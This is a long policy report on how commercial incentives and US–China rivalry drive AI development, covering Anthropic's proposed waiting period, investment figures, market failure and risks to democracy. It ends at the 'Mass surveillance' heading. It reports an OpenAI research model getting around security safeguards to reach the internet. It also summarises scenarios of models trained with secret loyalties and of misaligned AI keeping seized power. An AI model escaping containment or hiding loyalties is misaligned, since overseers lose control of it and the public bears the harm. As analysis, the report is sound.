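# Commercial incentives and international rivalry in AI development: how the two drive progress and how policy ranks the risks

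## Background: two races and three concerns

Two kinds of competition drive the development of artificial intelligence (AI). In the commercial race, companies compete for AI revenue, investment, staff and market share. In the international race, states, above all the United States and China, compete for economic or military advantage from AI. Each race has its own dangers, and a measure that reduces one danger can increase another, so policymakers have to decide which dangers to prioritize.

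A proposal from the end of November 2026 brings the two races into conflict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the US company Anthropic, outlined a law for companies that, like Anthropic, develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One rule would make a developer wait after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build the next. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Models cannot yet do this, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

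Suppose the rule delays the next model by three months, though the real delay would probably be shorter because engineers could keep working with older models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. Without that growth, the company would have lost about $5.4 billion in sales that quarter, and more if customers had left for a rival with a newer model. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models), which revenue from future models will have to cover.

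Anthropic's own conduct gives some idea of how heavy the burden of waiting is. It adopted a wait of 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require, and The Straits Times attributed the difference to investor pressure and the need to keep up with rivals. It also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that Amodei called "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company used the time to move over 100 staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A month earlier, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's prospectus for investors that it would do little pacing alone. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without a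 full halt, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research, the work that the waiting period would slow.

The harm a three-month wait might do to the United States depends on how far ahead it is. Researchers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the US frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. (Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them.) If the wait bound only US companies and Chinese developers kept their speed, it would use up three quarters of that lead. Other measures are hard to convert into months. The state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance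 gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Some observers doubt that a lead of months matters much, because new methods spread through the industry so quickly.

Who gains from the rule depends on whom it binds. If Anthropic waits alone, its US competitors gain customers. If every US company waits, their ranking stays roughly the same and Chinese developers gain on all of them. If Chinese developers wait too, no developer falls behind. In each case, people outside the industry face less risk, provided the companies use the time for safety work. Anthropic might also gain from a general rule, since it already follows part of the framework and its competitors would have to catch up.

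### The main actors

Three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead at the frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts these few leaders with a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. The Chinese companies compete with one another as well as with the US companies, so China has a commercial race of its own.

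The developers depend on suppliers of compute. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip supplier can profit from the race whichever developer wins it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centres and rent out computing time. Most of their capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, now goes into this business. They also own stakes in developers that rent from them. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

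The US government regulates AI companies, buys their products and controls what can be sold abroad. Its main tool against China is export controls, which are laws that restrict the sale of listed goods to named countries. In this case the goods are advanced AI chips. The Chinese government sets national targets and supports the companies that pursue them, but it did not start the industry. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any goals.

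Governments and their countries' AI companies do not always act as a single team. In February 2026 President Donald Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk, and the two sides were still in court in the autumn (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

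Progress is also easier to measure in the commercial race than in the international one. Companies can count revenue and customers, while advocates of the international race define winning in several ways, as research breakthroughs, control of technical standards, or the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* called the international contest "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds" and traced much of the talk about beating China to the AI industry itself. That does not prove the talk wrong, but it does mean that companies in the commercial race have a reason to describe the international one as urgent, which is relevant when weighing a developer's warnings about China.

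### The three concerns

The first concern, market dynamics, is how competition affects the behaviour of companies that may have no bad intentions. A developer in a hurry may cut testing short. It also has little reason to consider externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside the transaction that causes them. For example, if a customer pays for a model and a criminal later uses the same model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on the patients rather than on the buyer or seller. In a prospectus passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The victims would bear any losses that the insurers and the company could not pay.

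Externalities can also be positive. When a company publishes a safety method, its rivals can use it for free. Amodei accepts that commercial competition produces a "race to the bottom" but argues that a "Race to the Top" counteracts it, because companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He cites Anthropic's hiring as evidence. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own firm, and he concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that a company that pushes into the lead speeds up everyone else.

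The number of companies developing AI matters as well as their speed. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can afford it, and those few may gain a hold over customers and governments. This connects the concern about markets to the concern about democracy. Power concentration means economic, political or military power gathering in few hands, whether those of a company, an official or a state. Anthropic's share structure is a small example. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company of its seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. As counterweights, an independent trust chooses a majority of the board, and the company's legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, but the co-founders, trustees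 and directors don't answer to voters.

Democratic harm is damage to elections, rights, public debate or the checks on those who hold power. Companies and governments, including elected ones, can cause it. Cheap automated surveillance would be useful to an authoritarian state, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus, but the company's dispute with the Department of War concerned surveillance of Americans by their own government. Someone who worries about democratic harm may therefore fear a measure that gives the state control of AI almost as much as one that leaves AI to the market.

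The remaining concern is a rival nation's AI programme. In the US debate this nearly always means China's, though Chinese officials can raise the same concern about the United States. There are two versions of this concern, and a three-month delay matters more in one than in the other.

One version concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. Few leads have that effect. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and decades of stalemate followed. Those who fear a decisive advantage from AI think AI could be different, because a country whose AI improves itself might extend its lead faster than others could close it. If so, a lead of three months could be enough.

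The other race is over diffusion, the spread of AI into use across an economy, rather than over building the most capable model. Factories, hospitals and armies take years to adopt a new technology, so on this view a country loses little if it matches the best model three months late. A country with slightly weaker models could gain more from AI if its models were cheap and businesses adopted them widely. The Chinese models in the Mozilla comparison are far cheaper to use than their US counterparts.

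All three concerns are defined by what drives the danger, but researchers often classify dangers by how the harm comes about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, distinguishes malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. The same kind of harm can have different drivers. For example, developers could lose control of an AI system because a company was rushing to please investors or because a government was rushing to beat a rival. An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe therefore does not show how much either race contributes to the risk.

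### What "priority" can mean

People who say that one concern should have priority may mean that it is the greatest danger, that it deserves the next unit of effort, such as another researcher or million dollars, or that policies addressing it should prevail when they conflict with policies addressing another concern.

How much good extra effort does depends on the size of the danger, what others are already doing about it, and whether anything can be done. A senator might therefore think China's programme the greatest danger and still vote to spend the next million dollars on testing American models, reasoning that the armed forces and intelligence agencies already watch China closely and one more analyst would add little.

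When policies conflict, the choice between them depends on how much each option changes each danger, rather than on which danger is greater. Suppose a country faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from a rival's AI and a 4 percent chance of an equally bad one from its own companies' haste. If a three-month wait would raise the chance from the rival by 0.2 percentage points and lower the chance from haste by 1 point, the wait is worthwhile even though the rival is the greater danger. If the wait would raise the chance from the rival by 2 points instead, it would do more harm than good.

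Much of the public argument moves from one of these questions to another, typically from "China is the greater threat" to "so we cannot accept this rule". Amodei separates them. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and gives this as one reason for opposing a pause. Yet he wants US companies to slow down while export controls stay in place. Whether this combination would work depends on facts about technical leads and access to chips, and remains an open question even for someone who shares his ranking of the dangers.

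Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

### Chronology, 2017–2026

- July 2017: China's State Council, the national cabinet, issues its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives its goals as keeping pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, a breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and general world leadership by 2030.
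- October 2022: The US government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. Further summits follow in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and US technology shares lose about $1 trillion in value.
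- July 2025: Trump declares that America will win the AI race.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers.
- February 2026: Trump directs federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- June 2026: The White House issues an executive order on advanced AI. One day later a frontier developer proposes a federal framework that would override state laws, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) records. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft that, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would displace state AI laws for three years. Amodei calls for mandatory testing of advanced models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.
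- July 2026: Moonshot AI presents Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which causes anxiety in Silicon Valley, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower AI development. OpenAI delays training of its most powerful models after an internal model gets around security safeguards and reaches the internet. The White House takes steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
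- October 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus and agrees to an outside assessment by METR.
- November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange. On 30 November the company announces its training delay and 14-day wait. On the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports.
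- December 2026: Amodei's proposals meet a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

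## How commercial incentives drive AI development

The commercial race in AI runs in a cycle. Investors who expect revenue supply capital, which a developer spends on compute and staff. If the new model is better, the developer sells more and can raise more capital. A developer that waits three months before building its next model therefore loses three months of extra sales and may also find it harder to pay for later models.

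### The investment cycle

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 suggests how much investors will pay for expected revenue. The day before it set the price, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). This was about 22 times a year's sales at the third-quarter rate. Shares opened 34 percent higher, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion. Before fees, about $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and the rest went to Anthropic. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic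 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Most of a developer's money goes on compute. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on compute bought on short contracts, which Nolan reports cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and it is now replacing them with long contracts. Its spending commitments of about $895 billion equal 13 years of sales at the third-quarter rate, so it can meet them only if sales keep growing quickly. Skilled staff are expensive too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs paying around $400,000 and says that its competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures.

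The companies that build the data centres spend even more. Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Together that is $720 to $740 billion. The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

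These four companies and Oracle have also committed to spending more than $3 trillion in the coming years, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, accounts for over $1 trillion and Meta for over $800 billion. Slightly less than half of Meta's total is for data centre leases that have not yet begun, which it will pay off over up to 30 years. Some of the $3 trillion is unrelated to AI. Meta's figure includes consumer devices, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include long-term contracts such as content licences, as 金融界 reported in *AI基建竞赛持续升温* (2026). By that summer, Alphabet and Amazon were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said even $220 billion a year would not meet the demand for computing.

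Better models take more compute to develop. Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and found that this cost had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would be about 43 times as high after three years. More compute also improves a model after training, because with more computing time per question it can work through more intermediate steps before it answers.

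Better models have brought in revenue quickly. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue growth then slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The company roughly breaks even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from non-cash accounting charges.

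Chip suppliers have earned much more from the cycle. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue.

The cycle could also reverse. The return on data-centre spending depends partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money to honour their compute contracts, according to 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google all reported faster growth in their cloud businesses that summer, and they rent computing time to other companies too. But part of the revenue that seems to justify their spending comes from developers using investors' money, including money that the three cloud companies themselves invested. If investors lost confidence, the developers would order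 less compute, which would reduce cloud revenue and probably slow the improvement of models.

### When being first pays

A developer with the best model can charge more for it until a rival offers something similar. That may not take long, since Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind and much cheaper. Anthropic's accounts already show some pressure on prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue, roughly a tenth of what it gained from customers' higher usage. An early start doesn't guarantee a lasting lead either. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but by September 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game".

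Some early moves give a company a lasting advantage. A company that signs multi-year compute contracts early may pay less than its rivals for years. Customers who have built software around one model have to spend time and money to switch. A developer can also use its best model for research before anyone outside the company has access to it.

Fast imitation can make a developer hurry more, even though it makes a lead less valuable. Suppose a company has finished a model and expects a rival to match it in four months. If the company spends one of those months on extra testing, it loses a quarter of the time in which it can charge a premium. The loss is much smaller if the rival can only start copying once the model is on sale, because the four months then begin at release. The revenue lost to an extra month of testing therefore depends on whether rivals are copying the leader or making the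 same discoveries themselves.

### Private and public spending

The federal government would probably be paying for much of AI development in the United States if the state were its main driver. The federal budget has no single line for AI, so any comparison with private spending has to use rough substitutes. The table compares several of them with $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' forecasts for 2026. Federal fiscal year 2026 ended in September, so it covers nine months of calendar 2026.

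| Federal budget item | Amount ($ billion) | Private dollars per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous military systems, 2026 request | 13.4 | 54 |
| All federal information technology, 2026 | 134.0 | 5.4 |
| All Pentagon research and development, 2026 | 144.9 | 5.0 |
| Main AI items, 2027 request | 50.1 | 15 |
| Main AI items plus drones, 2027 request | 103.7 | 7.0 |

The closest match for 2026 is the Pentagon's budget request for autonomous systems, but most of that is for hardware. About $12 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The Pentagon's programme for its own AI computing centres had no funding that year, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

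The two other figures for 2026 cover far more than AI, which makes them useful as upper limits. One is the Pentagon's research and development budget, reported by GovCIO Media, which covers everything from missiles to medicine. The other is the federal technology budget, which includes ordinary computers and software. It combines $67.9 billion for civilian agencies with the Pentagon's request for $66.1 billion, both reported by FedScoop. Even if all of either budget had gone to AI, the four companies would have spent about five times as much.

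The government wants to spend much more in fiscal 2027, which began in October. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure (much of it government-owned), $2.9 billion for other AI projects and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. The table also includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department, which will partly support seven supercomputers, according to GovExec (2026). The AI items equal about 25 days of the companies' spending at its 2026 rate.

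The Pentagon may not get all of this money. Its AI and drone funding is part of a $350 billion request, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The administration hoped to pass the request through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Leading Republicans on the committees that write spending bills were unenthusiastic about the plan, as Lackey (2026) reported in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. An emergency spending request in June left out dedicated money for the AI software that the president had just ordered agencies to adopt. Lackey's company sells such software to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in a larger budget, but the emergency request does omit this funding. The Senate's defence bill later moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion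 into regular funding, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, though at least $9.4 billion of that is for missile defence.

The private figure is also imprecise. It includes data centres outside the United States and spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out Oracle and most of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend themselves. Classified programmes could add to the federal figure. These corrections are unlikely to reverse the result.

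The government has a lot of influence that costs it little, however, and a ratio of budgets leaves this out:

- **Permits.** A data centre needs permission to build and a connection to the electricity grid. If officials approve a $10 billion project six months sooner, the budget records little more than their salaries, but the owner can start earning half a year earlier.
- **Procurement.** A large government contract can persuade investors that a product has a future. The government can also stop buying, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026.
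- **Subsidies and loans.** A small subsidy can support a much larger loan. The Department of War requested $20 billion for an office that lends to companies important to national defence and that has authority to lend up to $200 billion. Its loans are not limited to AI, but they can go to critical technologies.
- **Export policy.** Export controls cost the government little to run, but they decide whether Nvidia can sell its best chips in China and what Chinese developers can train their models on.

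The comparison also leaves out public research, because much of it happened decades ago. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* cites federally supported atomic physics, which led to the atomic clock and later to GPS. The think tank argues that private money cannot replace this kind of research, because companies are best at research with a practical use in mind.

Profit explains the amount of money going into US AI, and the speed at which companies spend it, better than international rivalry does. If the Pentagon's AI budget request failed, the companies would keep nearly all their customers and could go on building. If private investors withdrew, no proposed government budget would come close to replacing their money. The government has more say over where companies build, what they may sell abroad and which of them get public contracts.

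### What companies have reason to neglect

AI companies have good reason to make improvements that their customers notice, such as better code, quicker answers and fewer mistakes. They also have good reason to do some safety work, because a business will stop paying for an AI agent that deletes its files.

Companies have less incentive to address harmful externalities, which Bengio and colleagues call a market failure because a product costs less to develop than it costs society as a whole. Companies have even less reason to act when the harms are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

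Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $300 million in lost sales and prevent an expected $1 billion of harm. If $100 million of that harm would have fallen on the company through lawsuits and lost customers, the company loses $200 million by testing, even though society gains $700 million. A company that looks only at its profits will skip the test. Its managers may care a great deal about safety, but if they run the test and a competitor does not, the competitor gains customers.

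Making companies pay for the harm they cause would change this calculation, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can do that. A victim may struggle to trace the harm to a specific design choice, especially since companies publish only part of what they know about their risks. Responsibility is also divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it, the one that deployed the application and the person who used it, and each can blame the others.

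Making a product more appealing can make it less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or supporting conspiracy theories, but scored about as well on standard tests. A customer choosing between them could easily pick the friendlier, less accurate one.

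Another neglected risk arises when many customers sensibly choose the same model. If hospitals, banks and schools all build on the best one available, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. Each customer considers its own risk, but no one has a financial incentive to consider the combined risk.

Since rivals can use published safety research for free, each company has a reason to do too little of it. Companies could share the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in a 2025 pilot. But competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from colluding against their customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint testing, shared incident reports and agreements to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Regulators could ask whether such cooperation restricts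 output or reveals sensitive business information. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even if they would win it, and wants Congress and regulators to state which kinds of safety cooperation are legal.

### Two decisions under pressure

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had since signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that its organisers cite this decision. The market-failure account would predict the decision, since a company that stops alone is at the greatest disadvantage when rivals are close behind. Anthropic may still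 slow down at times, and nine months after that decision it postponed its next training run. But it could reverse a voluntary delay, and outsiders can no longer hold it to a commitment to stop.

Competition doesn't make it impossible for an AI company to pause training, as OpenAI showed in 2026. It paused some training for two weeks in August, then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

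OpenAI gave up fairly little by pausing, though, since eleven days is about 9 percent of a four-month lead. It also had selfish reasons to act, because a model that gets out of its control could damage the company's own systems and reputation. The pause is therefore good evidence that a company will stop briefly after a visible failure, but weaker evidence that one would give up months of sales to prevent harm only to other people.

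### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument is that the market can partly correct its own failure, because recruits and customers reward responsible companies. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Some safety practices have spread. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. This fits Amodei's account, but companies may also have been preparing for laws or copying a document that is easy to write. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run. Anthropic's decision in February also suggests that the competition that is supposed to spread safety practices can weaken them.

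A race to the top on safety has a further limit, because recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. Developers keep much of their internal testing secret, and outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful. Customers also have more reason to pay for their own safety than for a stranger's. A race to the top is therefore most plausible for problems that affect customers, such as unreliable answers or leaked data, and least plausible for the harms to third parties that the market already neglects. Recruits may put more pressure on companies to prevent those harms, since some of them care about the public and learn more about a company than its customers do.

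Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. A defender could answer that the sale paid for the compute that keeps Anthropic influential, and that its founders and trust still have more control than ordinary shareholders. That control protects the managers from being voted out, but they still need to raise more money. A safety practice can spread whatever the motives of the company that started it, so the race to the top could work even if Karpf is right about Amodei.

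Karpf's objection to embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is more damaging. Amodei wants developers to give evaluators such as METR access similar to that of employees, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, while an evaluator at Anthropic works with the company's permission. If evaluators earn much less than the staff beside them, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if investors in Anthropic pay them equally well, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

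Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry. If other companies take these steps, it will be hard to tell whether they acted to attract recruits and customers or because the government asked them to.

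## Market concentration and harm to democracy

A concentrated AI market, or AI itself, could harm democracy in five main ways. Companies could turn wealth into political influence. AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. A small group could use AI to seize power, a government could watch its citizens far more closely, and AI-made content could corrupt public debate. Lobbying, surveillance and faked political messages already exist, while coups carried out with AI and rulers who no longer need their citizens' cooperation are forecasts.

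### From compute costs to political influence

Developing a model costs the same however many people use it. If development costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover only $10. Running the model costs extra for every customer, but the larger company can still charge less or spend more on its next model. Smaller companies then drop out or sell themselves to larger ones.

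The surviving companies can influence politics by paying lobbyists, funding campaign groups and offering officials well-paid jobs. They also know more about their models than the government does, so legislators who want to regulate AI have to ask them what is feasible. If the resulting rules are expensive to follow, they may keep new competitors out and protect the wealth that the companies use for lobbying.

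The market is already concentrated, but AI developers can't charge whatever they like, because cheaper Chinese models are nearly as capable. Chip suppliers have more power over prices, as Nvidia's profits suggest.

It is less certain that wealth lets AI companies control policy. The companies want different laws, and Amodei's proposals for binding rules have little support in the rest of the industry. The government also blacklisted Anthropic even though it was one of the most valuable AI companies. But companies that disagree about most things can still lobby together for what they all want, such as low liability for harm to third parties. Splitting one large company into three would not remove that shared interest.

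### Replacing the people rulers depend on

Even a ruler who cares nothing for the public needs people to pay taxes, fight and run the government. In fiscal 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of US federal revenue. Workers can strike and officials can resign, which gives them some power between elections and in countries without free elections.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could take away the power people have because the state needs their work. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue and do not need a productive population. In Drago and Laine's account, companies first use AI instead of hiring junior staff and then automate more senior jobs. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI, and governments come to rely on taxing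 those owners. The state then benefits less from providing schools, health care and political rights, so it has less reason to provide them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state. People could lose influence without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps people in slow or expensive roles loses business to one that replaces them, and a government that does the same may fall behind a rival state. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. For example, companies can use their profits from automation to lobby against limits on it, while the workers who want those limits lose bargaining power.

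*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an extreme version of a similar scenario, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen outside AI companies, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Even a developer that tested its model perfectly could contribute to the problem.

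Two counterexamples suggest that institutions can protect people who are not economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen democratic institutions while people still have bargaining power. A pessimist could reply that pensioners' votes count only because officials, judges and police enforce election results, and that AI might replace these workers too.

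Another objection is that replacing most workers is very different from replacing all of them. If AI does 90 percent of the work at a port, a strike by the people who do the rest can still close it, and they may be able to demand higher pay. Some skills are also hard to automate because they rely on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down. Drago discusses this barrier in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

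*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress. Progress could slow if investors stopped paying for compute, or if voters who were losing their jobs elected a government that restricted automation. The second possibility matters more here because people would be using their political power before they lost it.

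The weakest step in the argument is therefore the one from widespread automation to rulers who no longer need people. No government can yet run its army, courts and tax offices without them. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Several agencies cut off access within days, while the Department of War allowed 180 days to remove the models. The agencies relied on the models to different degrees, but they expected to manage without them.

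### Seizing power with loyal AI

People who attempt a coup need others to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The special forces refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three ways in which it might happen:

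- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that one person. An order to arrest the opposition then meets no resistance.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve that person's interests while it appears to serve its users. If the model helps build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the military might buy the result without knowing.
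- **Exclusive access.** A few people control models much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy. They use these abilities before others can catch up.

All three depend on AI that is much more capable and more widely deployed than today's, and on the conspirators avoiding discovery until it is too late to stop them. A secret loyalty would have to survive testing by the developer, its customers and perhaps the government. Exclusive access is hard to keep when several developers are a few months apart, although a company whose AI could improve itself might pull ahead. A mild version of exclusive access has already occurred. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that it considered so useful for cybersecurity that it briefed senior officials before giving outsiders access. It then offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work.

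A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since they could hardly rely on other people to control it. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could keep the power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it makes an attempt by careless ones more dangerous.

Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, and his co-authors recommend setting rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, auditing the systems for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest models. Davidson discusses the threat at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Shared access is the measure most clearly connected to market structure. If Congress, the courts and competing companies all have good models, a president or chief executive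 who tries to misuse one faces opponents with similar abilities.

### Mass surveillance

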